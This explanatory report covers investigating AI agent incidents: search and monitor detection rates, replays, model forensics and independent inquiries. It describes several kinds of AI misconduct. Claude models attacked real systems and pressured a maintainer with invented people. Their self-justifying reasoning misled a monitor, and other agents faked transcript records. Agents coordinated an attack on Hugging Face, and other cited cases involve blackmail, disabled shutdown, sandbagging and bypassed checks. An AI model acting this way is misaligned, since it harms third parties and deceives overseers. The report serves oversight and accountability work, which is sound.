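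The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The July search was incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search, and it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling files for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. A scan of these transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model gained administrator access to a third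 party's system and read one person's private information. An operator that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum in the EU's AI Act, might already have deleted the transcript.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

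That result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. By the rule of three, the rate of undiscovered incidents would be below one in 100 million, but only if the search detected every incident it came across. There is only weak evidence that it did. A search that detected 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four, and these four may have been easier to find because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

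The result also did not rule out less serious cases, and Anthropic disclosed some on 9 October. Claude had submitted forms it should not have, exploited a flaw in a university's server and obtained public data without paying the required fee. The company found these cases in the review of evaluation transcripts that it had begun in July, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. One was the false homicide tip, and the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

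| Case | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| The fourth incident | January 2026 | August, about seven months later | Preparing files for METR |
| The false police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September, 72 days later | The continuing review of transcripts |

Bad news from another company led to the first discovery, and preparations for METR's outside investigation led to the second; routine monitoring started neither. METR's involvement had therefore improved the search before its investigation began.

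### Estimating what a search missed

The results of a search don't directly show what it missed, but reviewers can estimate this in two practical ways.

Auditors can estimate how many violations a search misses by planting known cases. For example, an auditor adds 50 runs containing violations to the records without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the search finds 40 of them, it catches about 80% of such cases. If it also finds 12 real violations, the likely total of real violations is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15, so about three are still missing.

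Other industries have used this method for years. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration adds fictitious weapons to the X-ray images that airport staff check. Clinical laboratories in the United States must likewise test samples whose correct results only the regulator knows.

The auditor has to follow the planted cases through every stage of review. Suppose the first monitor flags 90% of them, later filters keep 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of what reaches them. The whole process then catches only 54%, although the operator can truthfully advertise a monitor that catches 90%. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters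 and reach a person.

The human stage is the least tested, although people are supposed to catch the monitors' mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues know of no company that has tested its human reviewers in this way and published the result. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers mistakenly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

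Planted cases also have to resemble real ones. An auditor who plants only blatant sabotage won't learn how well the search finds subtler sabotage. Even realistic tests probably overstate somewhat how well reviewers perform, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

The other method is to compare two independent reviews of the same records, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 violations, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If she also finds 60% of all violations, then her 15 are 60% of the total:

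estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

Between them the reviewers have found 23 different violations, so about two remain.

This works only if the reviews are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a violation because the first one found it. In practice, some violations are easier to spot, and both reviewers find those. Suppose there are 40 violations, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and each reviewer catches 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, each finds 18, with about 13 in common. The formula then gives 18 × 18 ÷ 13, which is again about 25. The reviewers have again found 23 between them, so they will conclude that they missed two violations when they actually missed 17.

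GovAI raises a similar objection to a figure from OpenAI, which reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, outsiders can learn very little from this figure about whether the monitor catches subtler cases.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one reviewer concentrates on payments and the other on emails, because their lists will barely overlap. Reviewers can make the assumption more plausible by using different methods on the same records and not sharing notes until both have finished. Since some violations are hard for everybody to see, it is usually safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

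### Using AI to screen AI

At the volumes described above, the second stage has to be automated as well. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about one in 2,000 of them. AI models summarise and filter the rest. Pistillo and colleagues also analysed OpenAI's figures, which imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 transcripts from its internal coding agents go on to further review.

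The most basic error is that some activity never reaches the screen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only work done through Claude Code, its coding tool, and missed calls to subagents. In August, Anthropic said it had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents. A screen can also be off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. A monitor that catches 90% of violations in the 70% of traffic it receives catches 63% of them overall, so an operator that publishes a monitor's sensitivity should also publish its coverage.

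A screen also depends on accurate records. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents learned to fake the commands and outputs in their transcripts, so a monitor that read only those transcripts would have been assessing actions the agents never took.

Anthropic found a less obvious error when it ran its existing monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. An AI monitor that read this reasoning accepted the claim and classified the activity as allowed. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, so it would probably have missed the incident. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the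 monitor flagged about 50%.

This could happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. It wrote a justification for its own use, and the monitor treated it as evidence. A human supervisor can make the same mistake with a confident employee, but the same monitor reads millions of transcripts, so a justification that misleads it once may mislead it every time.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from monitors altogether could cause them to miss some incidents. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model eventually recognised in its reasoning that it had attacked a real system. The monitor flagged that passage but none of the actions or their results, so it would probably have missed the incident without the reasoning. It might be better to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and flag a run if either pass finds a problem. This would produce more false alarms,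 and three incidents are too few to show how well it would work.

A monitor's instructions can also mislead it. Anthropic tested a different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions before they happen, on the same transcripts. It would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because it was instructed to leave hacking exercises alone and the attack looked like one. Using a different AI model as the monitor may reduce shared blind spots, but it would not fix misleading instructions.

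Even accurate flags are of limited use if they wait in a queue. In one incident OpenAI described, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. A backlog would add to such delays. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them.

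Reviewers could spend some of their time on transcripts that the automated stages flagged and then dismissed. This would be a sensible check, but the small sample would limit what it can show. If Anthropic's reviewers took ten of their 50 transcripts each week at random from the dismissed ones, they would read 520 in a year. Even if all 520 were harmless, by the rule of three up to 0.6% of the dismissed flags could still be real, which at the current rate is about 30,000 a year. Random reading can reveal a filter that regularly dismisses real violations, but if the filter does so only rarely, the company would learn more by planting violations and counting how many reach a person.

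## Reconstructing what the system did and why

Once a forum has picked a case, it still needs to know what the system did and why. Investigators have to infer this from whatever evidence survives, and they can easily get it wrong.

### The order of work

Investigators should preserve evidence first, because some of it disappears within hours. After the helipad flight, the authority would tell the company to stop deleting logs automatically, copy the drone's memory before anyone switches it on again, and keep the exact version of the planner and the map it used. For a software agent, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating AI models, lists the transcript and a snapshot of the files the agent was working on as the minimum to keep. Investigators need both to repeat the episode later.

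The next step is to build a timeline from independent sources, such as a drone's log, radar records and a hospital's cameras. If the company produced two documents from the same log, their agreement doesn't show that the log is accurate. The timeline should include what people knew at each moment and mark any gaps in the evidence.

Investigators should then list the rival explanations before testing any of them, including the dull ones. An explanation is useful at this stage if it predicts something the others don't.

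| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The map lacked the closed zone | Other drones with that map crossed the helipad too | Check their flights that day |
| The planner cut the corner to save battery | It takes the long way round on a full battery | Run the planner at both battery levels |
| The drone swerved to avoid something | The planned route misses the helipad, but the path flown does not | Compare the plan with the flight |
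| The receiver gave a false position | The log and the radar disagree along the rest of the route too | Compare the two tracks |

Finally, investigators should state their confidence in each finding separately. They might be nearly certain that the drone crossed the helipad and fairly confident that the planner was saving battery, but have no idea whether the controller saw an alert, because nobody kept a copy of her screen. A single verdict of "probably the planner" would hide these differences.

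### Causes and background conditions

In the most basic sense, a cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. Too many things pass this test. The drone would not have crossed the helipad if the hospital had never built one, or if the customer had ordered nothing that day. The helipad and the order were necessary, but they are background conditions, ordinary parts of the situation that are also present on many days when nothing goes wrong.

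The line between a cause and a condition depends partly on norms. Investigators usually single out as causes departures from what should have happened and things that somebody could have changed. A delivery company may regard crowded city airspace as a condition, while the authority regards the decision to fly there as a cause. Neither is making a factual error, so a good report explains where the investigators drew the line.

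Most incidents have several causes. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found that models it was testing had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then its normal practice. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks wrongly, so that they had no apparent solution, and that its testers had assumed they did not need to tell the models not to deceive people.

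Changing any one of these, or having a person watch the run, might have prevented the attack. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents at several organisations involved different failures, but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

The basic test of removing one factor at a time can also miss a real cause if another factor is enough to produce the same behavior. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding email and gave it a document revealing that the main client used the product for mass surveillance. The model raised the alarm in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this to 35%, but the rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together. Changing the client's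 country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference until they had removed other factors, so an investigator who tested one factor at a time would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

### Replaying a software agent

Investigators can test software agents in a way that crash investigators cannot test a crash. They restore the transcript up to a chosen point, usually just before the harmful act, change one piece of evidence, and let the agent continue. Because an agent's output varies from run to run, they do this many times both with and without the change, then compare how often the harmful act recurs.

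Suppose an office agent deleted a customer's records shortly after reading the message "cleanup approved". When the situation is replayed, the agent deletes the records in 60 of 100 runs with the message and 40 of 100 runs without it.

difference = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.069

95% margin of error = 1.96 × 0.069 ≈ 0.14

The message raises the rate by between 6 and 34 percentage points. It contributed, but the agent often deletes the records without it, so investigators should keep looking for other causes. If they had run only 20 replays of each kind and got the same percentages, the margin of error would be 30 points, and the message might have had no effect.

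The margin of error covers only chance variation between replays, not the effects of a badly made edit. For example, if an edit deletes a message but the agent's later notes still refer to it, the agent may be reacting to the contradiction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns of edits that remove a factor incompletely or change a second one by accident. The starting point also matters, because a replay that begins late keeps every bad step the agent has already taken.

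### How Anthropic changed its explanation

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 show how much these tests can change an explanation. At first, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software around a model) than to a fault in the models' alignment. Its instructions had told Claude that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. In their written reasoning, the models mostly described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its malicious package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then argued that this internet must be fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct.

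Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The misconfiguration was still a cause, since a sealed network would have prevented the incidents, but it was no longer a sufficient explanation.

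#### Replay

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to uploading the package, and added signs that the target was real, such as genuine security certificates. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If it had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

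The belief did make some difference, though. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. Habit also seems to have mattered. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

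Inserted evidence never reproduces the original surroundings perfectly, and in the longer replays another Claude model invented the outside world's responses. AI graders also classified most of the results, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

#### Questions

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human and collected the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, up to 88% of answers acknowledged that the plan might affect real systems. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, even though evidence that the systems were real had grown. When the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read, 27% of answers acknowledged possible harm, compared with 13% otherwise.

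When the model's answers acknowledged some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took that back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. These contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports. But small changes in wording changed the answers, and a model questioned in a replay may be composing a new justification.

In a related test, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of the evidence likely to come from real systems, while the model's reasoning during the incident clearly did so for 1%. The comparison is partly unfair because nobody asked the model that question during the incident. It is more telling that the model's reasoning described 72% of the evidence as part of the simulation.

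#### Interpretability

Interpretability tools examine the activity inside a model, and one that Anthropic used turns this activity into a paragraph of ordinary language. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the paragraph indicated that the surroundings were real. Other paragraphs described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

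This would be damning if the tool were reliable, but the tool can make things up. A model writing an argument for carrying on is literally building a justification, whether or not it believes the argument. Anthropic treats these results as weak support for the other evidence and inconclusive on their own.

#### The other models

The same tests pointed to a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. It acted against the site in 69% of unedited replays and in 67% of those edited to add further proof that the company was real. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining cases were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. When Anthropic asked the model who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

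In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that an unreleased research model had stopped when it realised it had attacked a real system. Replays from that moment suggest that this was lucky, and that the single transcript was very weak evidence of good character. The model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If not, it might have continued indefinitely, and Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

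Part of the explanation for Mythos 5's biased reasoning is a decision people made months earlier. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. Employees found the version without these exercises more usable, and the company released that one. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed. This may be the most useful finding for accountability, because a forum can question the people who made the choice.

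### A stated reason is a claim

Investigators should test a system's stated reason for its actions, as they would test a statement from the company that runs it. The reason may be true, and it is often the best source of ideas about what to test. But an agent can write a reason that looks sincere but has little influence on what it does.

AISI's separate investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It found that the model frequently attacked in replicas of the test, even ones where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13%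 for three other models.

The two investigations got different results from telling the model that the situation was real. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, a plain statement that the situation was real did stop the upload. Placement may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its statement right before the model's next action, where its reminders also worked best. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

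XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI also disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. In Anthropic's simulated version of the earlier incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. Mythos 5.1 did so only in runs where it had written that its surroundings were simulated. It was right, so it is hard to say what the 33% means for the real world.

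### Model forensics

Some researchers use the term "model forensics" for finding out why a model did something bad. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* starts from the premise that a bad action alone does not show its motive. If a coding agent deletes the program that monitors it, it may have been evading oversight or trying to make the software run faster. A simple filter that blocks deletions would be enough for an agent that only wanted faster software, but an agent that wanted to escape monitoring would look for a way around it.

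The post collects ten alarming episodes that seem to have had more innocent explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. In another, removing an instruction to consider its own goals cut a model's rate of blackmail from 86% to 18%, so the instruction does not explain all of the blackmail.

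*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, describes practice investigations in six test environments. Investigators read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then alter the environment to check what each hypothesis predicts. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library, but existing errors in the library blocked it from saving its work. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. If it honestly thought that the errors should stay, it should sometimes have advised other people to leave them, but it never did.

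The researchers had more trouble establishing whether the model knew that the user would object. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would look. If it knew, they expected it to choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut. It did not, but it may have misunderstood the choice or suspected a test, so they draw only a cautious conclusion from the lack of evidence.

Investigators can also be too quick to conclude that a system's behavior was innocent. A commenter on *Why did my model do that* disputed the claim that ambiguous instructions fully explained why OpenAI's o3 had deliberately underperformed in a test. The commenter pointed to more detailed experiments in which the consequences for the model also seemed to matter.

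The field mainly distinguishes misalignment, where a system knowingly violated the user's intent, from a mistake, where it caused harm without realising. Mythos 5 fits neither category very well. A system that argues itself out of noticing the harm has not exactly made a mistake, and "recklessness" seems a better word.

### Measuring intention after a crash

The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) offers a mathematical way to assess whether an agent's past behaviour was intentional. The method first appeared in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). Intention here means only the state of the world that the agent's actions work towards.

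Suppose a driverless car has hit a pedestrian. For each moment before the collision, the method calculates three probabilities of a collision: the highest that any reasonable way of driving could produce, the lowest, and the one produced by the way this car drives. From these it derives two numbers:

agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (actual − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The car had a lot of influence over the outcome and used most of it towards a collision. On sheet ice the probabilities might be 0.52, 0.48 and 0.51. The quotient is again 0.75, but we can learn almost nothing from it because agency is only 0.04. For a sequence of events, the method averages the quotients and gives more weight to the moments with more agency.

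Cano Córdoba tested this on a simulated street with a puddle and a parked truck that hid the pedestrian. He required agency of at least 0.5 for any verdict, then treated a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. He calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary. The original sequence gave a quotient of 0.73 and agency of 0.18, which was inconclusive. The method then varied the puddle, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Adding 20 variations raised the quotient to 0.84 and agency to 0.50, enough to find intention. The finding was correct, because he had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance.

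In a test of intention, a cautious car scored 0.14. A reckless car that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the method reached no verdict. This result is sensible for a test of intention, but such a test misses the kind of fault that Anthropic found in its models. A forum that asked only about intention might not hold a reckless operator accountable.

The result also depends on which ways of driving count as reasonable. Cano Córdoba excluded stopping when no pedestrian is near, since almost any normal driver looks dangerous by comparison. Even then, a high quotient might be a by-product of hurrying. The method also needs a model of the street and access to the car's decision rules. His model of the street had about 120,000 possible states, which a computer handles easily, but nobody could list the states of the internet that way for an AI agent.

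### What investigators cannot replay

Investigators cannot rerun the fatal 2018 crash of an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, to see whether brighter clothing on the pedestrian would have changed the outcome. They can feed the recorded sensor data into the same software and see whether it makes the same decision, but the recording only works as a test until the software does something different. If the car now brakes earlier, the rest of the recording still comes from a car that didn't, so a simulator has to estimate what would have happened, using assumptions about tyres and people.

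Agents that used live websites pose a similar problem, because the sites change and investigators can hardly repeat an attack on a real company. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model imitate the sites' responses. This solution is awkward for Mythos 5 because the central issue was how the model told real systems from fake ones, and every system in such a replay would be fake.

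Developers also replace models, and testing a newer model mainly shows how that model behaves, not the one it replaced. When Anthropic placed different models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 85%. An investigator who had only the newer model might have concluded that the incident was a fluke. Developers should therefore keep a frozen copy of any version involved in a serious incident, along with its settings.

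A frozen copy helps investigators only if they can use it. Kumari reports that American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that after the government lifted the controls, the company restored access only to a limited group of approved American organisations. A developer could also withdraw a model for its own reasons, including embarrassment.

Investigators who can't replay an incident must instead compare it with other runs of the same version. If the office agent had read "cleanup approved" in 40 earlier runs and never deleted anything, the message alone probably wasn't enough to cause a deletion. But by the rule of three, the true rate of deletion after reading it could still be as high as 7 or 8%, and those runs may have differed from the incident in ways that nobody recorded. An explanation based on such comparisons deserves less confidence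 than one that has held up over a few hundred replays.

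## Giving investigators independence, access and powers

Anthropic investigated its own models and decided which results to publish. Until it corrected its first explanation of the July incidents, outsiders had little other information about them. An outside investigation is meant to give people something other than a company's account of itself to rely on.

Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the delivery company asks a consultant to look into the helipad flight. It gives her one drone's log for one day, lets her talk to the people who maintain the maps, and edits her report before anyone else reads it. She may be scrupulous and still miss the 40 other drones that took the same route, because nobody showed her their logs. Before trusting an investigation, a reader should ask:

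- Who chose the investigators, and who can dismiss them?
- Who pays them?
- Who decides which questions and dates they cover?
- Which records and systems can they demand, and what happens if the company refuses?
- Whom may they interview, and may those people discuss confidential matters?
- Who controls what the public reads, and when?

Investigators' pay may matter less than their access and powers, though it tends to get the most attention. A paid investigator who can demand any record will usually learn more than an unpaid one who sees only what the company offers.

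### The air-accident model

People who want outside investigations of AI often point to aviation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes the country where an aircraft crashes responsible for starting an investigation. The investigation's only objective is to prevent further accidents, and the annex states that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability".

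In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates transportation accidents. Congress funds the board, and the president nominates its five members, who must be confirmed by the Senate. No more than three may belong to the same party. Operators must preserve wreckage and records, and investigators can enter accident sites, copy documents and subpoena witnesses. The board then publishes a probable cause and safety recommendations. It cannot write regulations or issue fines, so its influence rests on its credibility and on public pressure, according to the website PolicyRisk. However, the transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department.

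Even this board needs help from the companies it investigates. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and others to take part as "parties", because they know the aircraft best. They help to collect facts but may not send lawyers or insurers, and they don't write the conclusions. The encyclopedia article *National Transportation Safety Board* mentions a study by the research organisation RAND that urged the board to rely less on these representatives and more on independent investigators. The board can also expel a party. In 2018, after a fatal crash in California involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Tesla published its own account while the investigation was under way, and the board removed it. (Tesla said that it had withdrawn.)

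The board's separation from questions of blame is the most debated part of the model. It is mainly meant to encourage candour. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt is more likely to admit it if her statement won't help anyone punish her or sue her employer. US law therefore keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual findings. Separation also lets investigators pursue causes that no court would punish, such as a confusing display, and keeps them from stopping once they find a culprit.

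Separating safety investigations from decisions about blame has drawbacks. Bereaved families often want to know who was at fault, and they may not learn this from a safety investigation. Courts and prosecutors may have to collect much of the same evidence again. The separation is also incomplete, since a finding that an operator failed to watch the road reads like blame whatever its legal purpose.

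For AI agents, the argument that confidentiality encourages candour seems to apply to only some of the evidence. An agent's transcript is finished before anyone opens an investigation, so withholding it from a court doesn't make it more candid. But the engineer who left a network open has the same reasons to keep quiet as the mechanic. It would make sense to give logs and transcripts to both safety investigators and courts, and to protect only what employees tell the safety investigators.

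Companies may still resist. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that incident reporting could lead to litigation, and that a proposal with that effect would be unlikely to succeed. This is a practical reason to offer companies some protection, but hardly one to keep incidents secret.

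### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

No accident board existed to investigate the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Instead, OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had shared an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

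| | US accident board | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of investigators | President and Senate appoint the board | OpenAI agreed to let them in |
| Payment | Congress | No fee, but about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits |
| Scope | The board decides | OpenAI set the dates, and the agreement listed seven questions |
| Records | The board can demand them | Investigators could only ask |
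| Interviews | The board can compel witnesses | Nine researchers agreed to talk in some depth |
| Publication | The board decides | OpenAI could redact anything non-public, apart from the general scope and terms |

The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they collaborated, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the answer was useful. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs in the test could not be attacked in the required way, which drove many agents to look for ways to cheat.

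The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nor did it cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident. The investigators could therefore explain much more about the agents than about the people who ran them.

The day before it reached the agreement, METR had published its view of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it asked for the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. OpenAI eventually supplied most of the relevant transcripts, and its researchers answered questions, but the investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95%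 of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable safety precaution in July, but it ruled out the kind of replays that later changed Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents.

### How more data changed the findings

The original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, after they had described the gaps in their evidence.

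| Visit | Evidence | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; all 1.2 million message-board entries arrived late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts and more time with the entries | A map of the board's main topics, but little idea how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A history of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery of falsified records |

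The way OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as their number. It had assembled the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that worked well for finding the break-in but was poorly suited to finding the agents who had prepared for it. The investigators suspected that the set held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and put the share at roughly 30%.

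For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to pick out the agents that had used the message board in the relevant week. To test the new set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents look for the author of each. They traced 93 messages to the exact action that posted them and six more only to an agent. They could not trace the remaining one. With one failure in 100, they could be 95% confident that agents outside the set had written less than about 5% of the messages. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

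The extra evidence corrected some basic mistakes. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in a project, but it was part of the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. A first search for deception had also missed the agents' tampering with their own records. A later search specifically for tampering found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked a command or its result.

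The public explanation of the motive also changed. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that most of the agents joined the attack to learn more about a scoring program, which they believed would check how they had obtained the answers to their test. People had previously thought the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal those answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce them. A company that accepted the first explanation might have concentrated on hiding the answers better, which would have left the agents' main motive in place.

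Three people could not read this much material in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. The investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it made mistakes, missed important findings and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an analysis agent wrote an account of an agent that had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review that account, and it suggested that the account might be too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

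The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but were not confident they would have caught one. They checked samples by hand and said they were less sure of their findings than they would be for a simpler incident. A second reading by another company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI could have accepted the risk to its confidential data.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's own response was outside the investigators' scope, so the dates of the early warnings come from the company's technical report, which it published on the same day.

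| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test whose agents are using a message board; the staff on call advise that nobody needs to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server and shut it down |
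| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

About 55 days passed between the first sighting of the message board and the discovery of what the agents had done with one. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

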